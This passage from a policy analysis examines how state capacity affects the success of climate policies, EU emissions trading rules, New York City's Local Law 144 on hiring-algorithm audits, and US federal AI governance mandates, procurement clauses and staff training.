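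The study's comparison of single policies and mixes has a different weakness. It includes only successes, so it shows how large they were but not how often each approach succeeded. Suppose governments try 100 bans alone and 100 bans in a mix. Twenty of the lone bans cut emissions by 13%, five of the mixes cut them by 32%, and the rest do nothing. The successful mixes look far better, but across all attempts the average cut is 2.6% for lone bans and only 1.6% for mixes.

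A larger fall in emissions also does not prove that the instruments were complementary. If a ban alone cuts emissions by 13 points and a tax alone by 25, a joint cut of 32 is more than either achieves alone but less than their sum of 38, so their effects overlap. Stechemesser and colleagues call their evidence on complementarity suggestive and say they cannot rule out that one policy dominated a mix or that another weakened it.

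A policy counts as "alone" here if the country adopted or tightened no other policy around the same time, even though dozens of older ones may have remained in force. A successful carbon tax may have relied on an experienced tax office and on building codes from a decade earlier. The successes of single policies are therefore evidence that a new measure doesn't always need other new measures alongside it, but not that it could have worked without any support.

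Some reports of the study instead understated the policies' success. The University of Oxford's *96% OF CLIMATE POLICY SINCE 1998 FAILED* apparently bases its figure on 63 successes out of 1,500 policies, but the 63 are falls in emissions, most of which matched several policies. The method also could not detect small effects, since a fall had to reach between 4.5% and 13% to count. INET Oxford's *Background* similarly reports that bans on coal plants or combustion-engine cars brought no major reductions when used alone. Governments often announce such bans many years before they take effect, so a search for sudden falls near the date of adoption would miss any later benefit.

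Several scientists raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*. Michael Grubb of University College London said the study missed the cumulative effect of thousands of smaller efforts. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London noted that most climate policies work slowly, by changing new equipment and infrastructure. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics cited Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, which created five-year carbon budgets but no sudden fall in emissions. Peter Barbrook-Johnson of Oxford warned that individual findings may be hard to rely on. Yet he and Grubb accepted that combinations work better, so the critics mainly dispute how many effective policies the study overlooked.

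The study's most serious gap on state capacity is that it does not measure the staff, budgets or skills of the agencies involved. It mentions limited capacity only as one possible reason why some developing countries had not adopted certain policies. A government that can introduce five measures at once may also have unusually capable ministries, which could explain some of the apparent success of the policy mix.

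### Evidence from newer studies

In *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026) used a new version of the method to repeat the study's 2022 forerunner on European road transport. They broadly confirmed its main conclusions but linked additional policies to lower emissions. They also showed that breaks in neighbouring years look so similar in the data that the method cannot reliably identify the exact year. Moving a break by one year can change which policies are in the window, so it is less certain which policy mixes succeeded than which falls in emissions occurred.

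*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, relating 3,917 policies in 43 countries to emissions per unit of economic output between 2000 and 2022. Each additional policy was associated with a reduction of about 0.055%, so 100 more policies would be associated with a reduction of about 5%. But emissions per unit of output fell faster in countries that concentrated on a few types of instrument or a few sectors than in countries that spread their efforts widely, which at first seems to contradict the case for mixes. More than half of Estonia's policies were economic instruments such as taxes and subsidies, and since 2012 more than half of Israel's have been regulations. Both countries achieved relatively large reductions, while Indonesia, which used a more even range of instruments, achieved only small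 ones.

The two findings are compatible. Two or three well-chosen instruments may do better than one, while a country that tries every kind of instrument may do none of them well. Gunningham and Sinclair raised the same objection to using every instrument at once. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues attribute much more to policy than Stechemesser and colleagues do because they count gradual change. They estimate that policy avoided about 3.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022 alone, whereas Stechemesser and colleagues put the total reduction from the successful interventions they identified at 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. However, Arvanitopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier study's design supports stronger conclusions about cause.

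Climate studies also come closer to measuring capacity. Climate policies were associated with faster emissions reductions in countries that had a dedicated energy or climate ministry. But a ministry can be understaffed, and a government that creates one probably already cares more about the problem. The result is consistent with the idea that capacity makes policies more effective, but it can't show how much capacity a policy needs.

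### When an emissions cap cancels the gain

Adding an instrument can also fail to reduce total emissions. The EU Emissions Trading System caps the total emissions of power stations and industry, and companies must hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes, and a subsidy for wind farms then cuts emissions from power stations by 10 tonnes. The power companies need 10 fewer permits, so the permit price falls and factories buy the spare permits, which keeps total emissions at 100 tonnes.

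| | Power stations | Factories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Cap and subsidy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cap and subsidy, with 10 permits cancelled | 50 | 40 | 90 |

When emissions are capped, a subsidy that cuts them in one sector frees permits for others to use, which economists call the waterbed effect. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2021) puts the effect at 100% under a fixed cap and at zero under a simple carbon tax, which involves no permits. If *W* is the size of the effect, a subsidy that cuts 10 tonnes in one sector reduces total emissions by 10 × (1 − *W*) tonnes. The subsidy may still be worthwhile if it makes wind power cheaper or leads politicians to accept a lower cap later.

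British power stations belonged to the EU emissions trading system in 2015 and 2016, so when they burned less coal, they freed permits for companies elsewhere. Stechemesser and colleagues could detect the fall in Britain, but a small rise spread over many other countries would not register as a break. Any such rise was probably small at the time, because Europe had far more permits than it needed. The campaign group Sandbag (2016) estimated that companies would use only 2–8% of freed permits in the short term, and that almost all the rest would eventually enter a new reserve. Whether Britain's coal cuts reduced Europe's total emissions therefore depended on what the EU did with that reserve.

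The EU had already withheld 900 million permits from auction between 2014 and 2016, as Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading* explains. In 2019 it began moving surplus permits into the Market Stability Reserve, and in 2023 it began cancelling those above a limit. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) sets out the current rules:

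| Surplus permits in the market | What happens over the following year |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | The reserve takes 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

Suppose the surplus is 1,200 million permits and a country closes coal plants that would have used 10 million. If nobody else uses those permits, the surplus rises to 1,210 million and the reserve takes an extra 2.4 million in the first year. If the surplus stays above 1,096 million for five years, the reserve takes about 7.5 million of the 10 million. Once the reserve is full, the EU cancels whatever else enters it, so about three-quarters of the benefit would remain.

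The benefit depends heavily on timing. CE Delft expects the surplus to fall to 833 million permits around 2030, after which the reserve will stop taking permits and closing a coal plant will again free them for other companies. A policy announced far in advance can even increase total emissions. If companies expect a future coal phase-out to make permits cheap, they save fewer now, the surplus shrinks and the EU cancels fewer. Willner and Perino (2022) argue in *Beyond Control* that the reserve is a central reason the EU's mix of emissions trading and overlapping policies is incoherent.

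By mid-2026 the EU had cancelled about 3.4 billion permits. In April the European Commission proposed ending cancellation, partly because of high energy prices. CE Delft, working for the Dutch environmental group Natuur & Milieu, estimated that this would double the reserve to 800 million permits and eventually add about 400 million tonnes of emissions (range: 200 to 600 million).

Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep cancelling permits in the reserve but raise the threshold from 400 to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). On CE Delft's reasoning, the extra 300 million permits could allow up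 to 300 million tonnes of additional emissions. The Commission's wider revision of the trading system, proposed in July, also covers the reserve, so a country that closes a coal plant today cannot be sure how much this will reduce Europe's total emissions.

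## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's law on hiring software offers much more direct evidence about state capacity than the climate studies do, because researchers counted how many employers published the required audits, and state auditors then examined the city's enforcement. In November 2021, the City Council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, whose usual work includes business licences, unpaid wages and deceptive prices, wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

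### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to give a candidate a score, label or recommendation, if that output replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. It covers screening at any stage, for jobs at an office in the city and for remote jobs tied to one. It does not cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants, according to the city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023).

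The law's reach depends mostly on the word "substantially". The department's final rule, which accompanies the text of New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), limits the term to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

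The law applies to an employer that rates applicants by giving 40% of the weight to a software score, 35% to an interview and 25% to references. If the employer moves five percentage points from references to the interview, the score and the interview each count for 40% and the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

### The audit and the impact ratio

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer chooses the auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

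The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share in the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio. The department's rule includes an invented audit, from which these figures come:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
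| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black applicants the calculation is (170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797), or about 0.84. The auditor repeats it for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. Among those combinations, white men have the highest rate in this example.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In the city's full example, only Native American women fall below it, and selecting one more of the 17 who applied would raise their ratio to 0.90. They also make up less than 2% of the applicants, so the city's rule lets the auditor leave them out.

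When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 are men, it selects women at a quarter of the men's rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

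### Notices and penalties

At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that expects the maximum penalty and cares only about money will pay for the audit when the chance of punishment is above about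 3.7%.

That threshold is probably too low, because publishing an audit also creates legal risk. Rejected applicants or federal officials could use a poor impact ratio to help bring a discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more than the city's fine. An employer that suspects its software is biased therefore has the most reason not to test it.

### Few audits and no way to count violations

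About five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies that the law would cover, they found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they could have missed some documents, but the researchers checked the findings and asked employers to correct errors.

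The 95% of employers with no published audit may or may not have broken the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may have decided that their managers' opinions outweigh the software's score, or may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violator from an exempt employer.

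The students found audit reports from 14 of the 267 employers, but they could not determine what share of the employers using a covered tool had published one. That share would be 100% if only those 14 used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did. A more thorough search for reports would not have resolved the uncertainty.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to give up the tools altogether, even without enforcement. If success means a change in behaviour, this is modest evidence against the strong thesis that no AI law succeeds without added support. Whether applicants gained depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the software treat them.

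### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers put the reports in different places. Some new audits replaced old ones at the same web address, so job seekers could not see whether the results had improved.

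About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant tracking software. This suggests that the audits cover a small part of automated hiring. The difference does not measure lawbreaking, because such software can organise applications without scoring anyone.

In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues had collected earlier, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Most of the tools may be fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason to keep them private or to decide that the law did not cover them. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers' freedom to do so helps explain the high published scores.

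Missing data make the ratios even less reliable. Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, so they leave out people who did not state it. The city's example has 250 such applicants. Suppose 60 of them are Black and the tool selected ten of those 60. Counting them would lower the selection rate for Black applicants from 44% to 40% and their impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that the real tools could often breach the four-fifths rule once missing data are taken into account.

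Auditors can also combine data from many employers, even when the employers hire for different kinds of job. A tool that favours men for engineering posts and women for clerical ones could then have a combined ratio close to 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Enforcing the current rules more fully would produce more audits with the same defects.

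### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to Hoodline (2026), the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had not tried to find out why it received so few complaints.

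The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These are possible violations, and one company may account for several.

Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had already published an audit, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The department was therefore checking employers that had made at least some effort to comply, using public evidence, and it still missed most of what the auditors noticed. Neither review provides evidence about employers that published nothing.

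The department's lack of expertise is part of the explanation. In June 2025 its then-commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). However, the department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had already advised it on the rules. According to DLA Piper, the auditors found that the department used neither when judging possible violations.

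The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence means little, because null compliance hides violations from an agency that does not look for them. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and more use of the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had identified.

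### What more money would have fixed

New York City's law came into force without new resources, and officials enforced it badly, as the strong thesis predicts. But three separate weaknesses contributed to the poor enforcement, and more money would have fixed only part of the problem.

More state capacity would have helped most with reviewing the published audits. The workload was small. If each of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found took two days to check, one trained analyst could have checked them all in about four months. Part of the failure was organisational. The department did not use its own workbook, and clearer instructions for helpline staff would have cost very little.

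More funding would not have fixed the law's narrow definition. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. More inspectors could discover that a company's managers simply approve whatever the software recommends, but they could do nothing about a company that really does give its interviews as much weight as its software.

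The department wrote this test, so it could widen the test by amending its rule, within the limits of the statute. That would take political support more than staff. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition. State legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap and let applicants sue employers and the tools' developers and vendors.

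The reliance on complaints is harder to classify. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, any notice they received and the violation they suspect. Applicants who received no notice will rarely know that software rejected them, let alone its name, so an employer that hides its tool also prevents complaints about it. A better helpline would have delivered more of the complaints that people made, but it would not have produced complaints from applicants who did not know a tool had been used.

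Money could have paid for staff to look for violators instead. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The auditors have the better case, at least for simple checks. The law's text does not require a complaint before a penalty can be imposed, and anyone can read a company's careers page. The auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sell or use the tools.

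A small change to the duty could still save much of that searching. The city could require every large employer to file either its audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be visibly breaking the law, and inspectors could focus on doubtful statements. The city would need to maintain a register, which Gerchick and colleagues also recommend for published audits, but that is cheaper than investigating thousands of employers one by one.

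### What changed in 2026

The department now has more money. In December 2025 Zohran Mamdani, then mayor-elect, said that funding was a critical reason the city was not enforcing some recent laws, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025). He was speaking about city laws in general. His new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

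Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine testified to the City Council in May that the department had a budget of about $78.5 million for the coming fiscal year and would receive 181 new posts by fiscal year 2029 (Levine, 2026). It had filled 409 of its 561 authorized posts, leaving 152 vacant. He said the first new posts would go towards carrying out major new laws. His long list of recent cases covered delivery apps, restaurants, a storage company and a used-car dealer, but included no case about an employer's hiring software.

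Law firms have nevertheless predicted stricter enforcement. In January DLA Piper told employers they might expect a "new phase" of enforcement. In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) cited the department's extra staff, new research and analytics division and interest in algorithmic decisions, and advised companies to list their hiring tools. The advice is sensible, and the department is more active than before. But both firms sell help with compliance, and neither forecast is evidence that the city has punished anyone under Local Law 144.

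There is no sign of a new rule either. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on subjects from hidden fees to horse-drawn cabs, but none on hiring algorithms. The city's page for the existing rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows only the version that took effect in July 2023. The agenda does not rule out an amendment, since it also omits a proposed rule on AI chatbots that WilmerHale mentions. For now, the department has more staff but the same narrow definition. If it uses some of that staff to enforce this law, the results will be a fairly clean test of how much capacity can achieve without a change in the rules.

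The City Council has so far called for more study without imposing new duties. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' obligations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine appeared at a council hearing on AI in October, shortly after giving a speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

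A May 2026 bill would create a city AI office that runs an online complaint portal, does public outreach and can recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The portal would avoid the misdirected telephone calls, and outreach might teach more applicants about their rights. But applicants would still need to know that an employer had used a tool before they could complain about it.

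## US federal agencies: AI duties, staff training and purchasing rules

New York City could not tell which employers used hiring software. The US federal government should have had an easier task when it wrote rules for its own use of AI, because it can order its departments to report and can send auditors to check. However, federal agencies do not pay a fine for ignoring the rules, so compliance depends on instructions, publicity and political pressure.

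### Who had to do what, and by when

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020, and President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI the same month. The Advancing American AI Act followed two years later. Much of the work fell to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes management rules for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service.

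| Source of the duty | Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | OPM | Send Congress a plan for an AI job category | May 2021 |
| AI in Government Act | OMB | Issue guidance on buying AI and reducing bias | October 2021 |
| AI in Government Act | Agencies | Publish plans for following that guidance | April 2022 |
| AI in Government Act | OPM | Create the job category and estimate each agency's AI staffing needs | July 2022 |
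| Executive Order 13960 | Most civilian agencies | Publish an inventory of their AI uses every year | First due March 2022 |
| Advancing American AI Act | Agencies | Keep and publish the same kind of inventory | Continuing |

The executive order also listed nine principles, such as accuracy and regular monitoring, and required agencies to write a plan for correcting any use that violated them. It exempted the military, intelligence agencies and independent regulators. The Advancing American AI Act made the inventory a statutory duty, so a president can no longer cancel it alone.

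An earlier order, Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, told OMB to advise agencies on regulating private companies' AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish plans by May 2021.

### What researchers could verify in 2022

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that officials had carried out each of 45 requirements in the two executive orders and the AI in Government Act. By November 2022 they could confirm only about a quarter. Officials had missed the deadline for seven others, and the status of 26 remained unclear.

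The failures included all four duties with deadlines in the AI in Government Act. OMB missed its deadline for writing guidance, so agencies could not publish their plans for following it on time.

Agencies did little better at publishing plans for regulating private AI. Five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish one did so. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, published no plan.

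Of the 220 agencies that may have needed an AI inventory, 168 had none. Some of them may have had no AI to list, so Lawrence and colleagues checked the 49 agencies where an earlier survey had found AI. Twenty-three of these had published no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. The Homeland Security inventory left out the facial recognition system that border officials use on travellers, although the border agency had described the system on its own website.

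Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, which vague orders made worse. The orders did not make clear which agencies they covered, whether a department should report for the offices beneath it, or whether an agency without AI had to say so. A missing inventory therefore did not show whether an agency had failed to comply, just as a missing bias audit in New York did not show whether an employer had.

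Lawrence and colleagues have stronger evidence that the orders were vague than that agencies lacked capacity. Anyone can see the ambiguity by reading the orders, but the researchers inferred weak capacity from missing documents without measuring staff or budgets. They acknowledge other explanations, including that agencies may have paid less attention to an order from a president about to leave office. After they released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation before the paper appeared the following August. These agencies responded quickly to publicity, so they had probably lacked motivation more than capacity.

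### Better compliance in 2024, with little new money

The Biden administration tried again with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and OMB memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Every agency had to name a chief AI officer by late May 2024 and, by September, either publish a compliance plan or state in writing that it did not use AI. An agency that did neither would visibly be in breach, so the rule worked like the signed statement that New York could demand from employers.

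Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked 266 agencies in October 2024. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement, compared with 12% for the earlier plans on regulating private AI. The comparison is rough because the two duties covered different agencies and subjects. Wang and colleagues also report that GAO, Congress's auditor, found that officials had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined on AI management and talent, which were due in March 2024.

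About 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Apart from the Department of Defense, which sought $435 million, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for their chief AI officer's staff and operations. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000, so the average request would have paid for about one senior specialist. Of the chief AI officers whose names agencies had published, 89% already held another major post, such as chief information officer.

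This is evidence against the strong thesis that no AI law succeeds without added support, at least where success means that officials take the required steps. The new orders were clearer, OMB gave agencies a template, and the White House followed their progress closely. That attention took far less money and hiring than building an expert office in every agency, though a defender of the thesis could still count it as added political capacity.

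The plans were much weaker than the 86% suggests. Of the 42 agencies that filed a full plan, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards and nine explained how the safeguards would work. Two-thirds of the plans listed barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of resources, skilled staff or suitable technology. Of the 266 agencies, 211 had published neither a plan nor a statement, and nearly all of those were small.

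### How the 2025 memoranda changed the rules

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In April, OMB replaced its memorandum on using AI, M-24-10, with M-25-21, and its memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The White House (2025) said the new memoranda would remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions, while MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that they largely pursued the same goals as the old ones.

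Under revised guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies kept their chief AI officers, inventories and compliance plans. They must still test the riskiest systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. But OMB merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one "high-impact" category and dropped a separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The purchasing memorandum added a preference for American AI. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, reports that the memorandum also includes protections for interoperability, which make it easier to change suppliers.

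A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This test resembles New York's, under which the law does not cover a hiring tool if managers give other criteria equal weight. In August 2026, OPM told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). Each agency makes the first judgement about its own systems and can save itself work by deciding that one is not high-impact.

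OMB had not replaced either 2025 memorandum by July 2026, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda. It instead added rules on what agencies buy. A December 2025 memorandum set contract terms for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a March memorandum, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), OMB told agencies to report technology contracts to it and share information about their purchases.

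### Inventories and unused boards in 2026

Recent reviews show that a published plan can be a poor guide to what an agency later does. The Small Business Administration (SBA) is one of 24 major agencies that all posted compliance plans in 2024 and had to convene an AI governance board by May of that year. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that its board had still never met, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA was testing several AI systems without a finished AI strategy or a policy on generative AI, and it had published its first inventory in March, two months late.

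That inventory left out a pilot system that screens pandemic loans for fraud. The inspector general considered the system high-impact because it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed. More staff would not necessarily settle this kind of dispute, since the managers knew about the system but read the definition of high-impact differently. A meeting of existing officials also costs little. The managers said they had concentrated on networks and other basic technology, so AI governance seems to have been a lower priority. The SBA has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

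Homeland Security did better on the formal requirement, as GAO found in February 2026 that its latest inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. An inventory can therefore comply with the law without helping outsiders judge whether a tool makes too many mistakes.

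### What a contract can require

A federal agency can use a purchasing contract to do some of what a regulator does. Before signing, it can demand test results and documentation. While the contract runs, it can do its own testing, limit what the vendor does with government data and require notice of changes. When the contract ends, it can require the vendor to help it move to another product.

The penalty for breaking the terms is lost business. If a vendor would save $100,000 by skipping tests but lose $400,000 in profit if caught, testing is cheaper on average once the chance of being caught is above 25%.

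OMB's December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for language models. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must supply documents describing a model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report problems.

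The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, then wrote a standard contract clause. After two rounds of comments it issued the final text in late September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe its main terms:

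| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Changes to the model | The vendor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful |
| Violations | The vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours |
| Data | Hosting and support companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires |
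| Conflicting terms | The clause overrides the vendor's own terms of service |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time |
| Exit | If the government ends the contract for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the order |

The limit on exit costs protects vendors but can make agencies reluctant to leave. If an agency cancels a $2 million order and decommissioning costs $800,000, the vendor owes at most $500,000, and the agency must pay the other $300,000 as well as the cost of a replacement. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that leaving a cloud provider can mean rewriting applications, transferring large datasets and retraining staff. An agency that cannot afford these costs may keep a poor product despite its right to suspend it.

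An agency may also have to stop using a product without warning, so it may need an exit plan even for one that works well. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Department of Defense disagreed over how the military could use its model.

The GSA clause applies only to products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would not cover a conventional statistical model that scores loans for fraud, even though that model's errors could do more harm than those of a chatbot that drafts letters.

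Some of the clause's terms are also hard to test, and as with fairness in hiring, more testers would not help without an agreed definition. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. GSA removed most of the earlier drafts' references to "unbiased AI principles" and now asks vendors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change because she considers the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording was better but still open to political misuse.

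### When buyers cannot judge the product

Even clear contract terms do little if the buyer cannot tell a good product from a bad one. Suppose two vendors promise equally safe systems. One has tested properly and charges $1.1 million, while the other has not and charges $1 million. If the buyer cannot tell their test reports apart, the cheaper bid wins, and the careful vendor learns to stop doing the testing that the contract was supposed to ensure.

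*One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grantmaking, notes that exaggerated marketing makes it harder for agencies to choose AI tools. Officials must also recognise a product as AI before they can attach AI conditions to it. A standard clause means each office doesn't have to draft its own terms, and agencies could use shared purchasing data to learn from each other's bad experiences. But someone still has to use the government's testing rights and understand the results.

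The AI Training Act of October 2022 gave OMB a year to provide a training programme for staff who buy AI or manage the programmes that use it, and required OMB to update the training at least every two years. The courses had to cover how AI works, how agencies could benefit from it, and risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. GSA has since offered online courses with separate tracks for buyers, leaders and technical staff.

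The Act requires OMB to measure participation and consider participants' feedback, but not to test what they learned. No public evaluation appears to have measured whether trained buyers make better decisions. A fairly cheap evaluation could give trained and untrained buyers the same vendor reports containing planted errors and compare how many each group finds. New York's state auditors made a similar comparison when they rechecked companies that the city's department had already reviewed.

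*One Bad NOFO?* points out that the Act's training also does not explicitly cover grant specialists, although federal grants pay for AI too. Some agencies train staff whom the Act does not target. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that new foreign service officers now take a module on which AI tools to use and which uses to avoid. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, but that figure does not measure whether they notice its mistakes.

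### Hiring drives, staff losses and empty posts

A short course cannot turn a contracting officer into a machine learning specialist, and the government struggles to recruit specialists. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% went into government.

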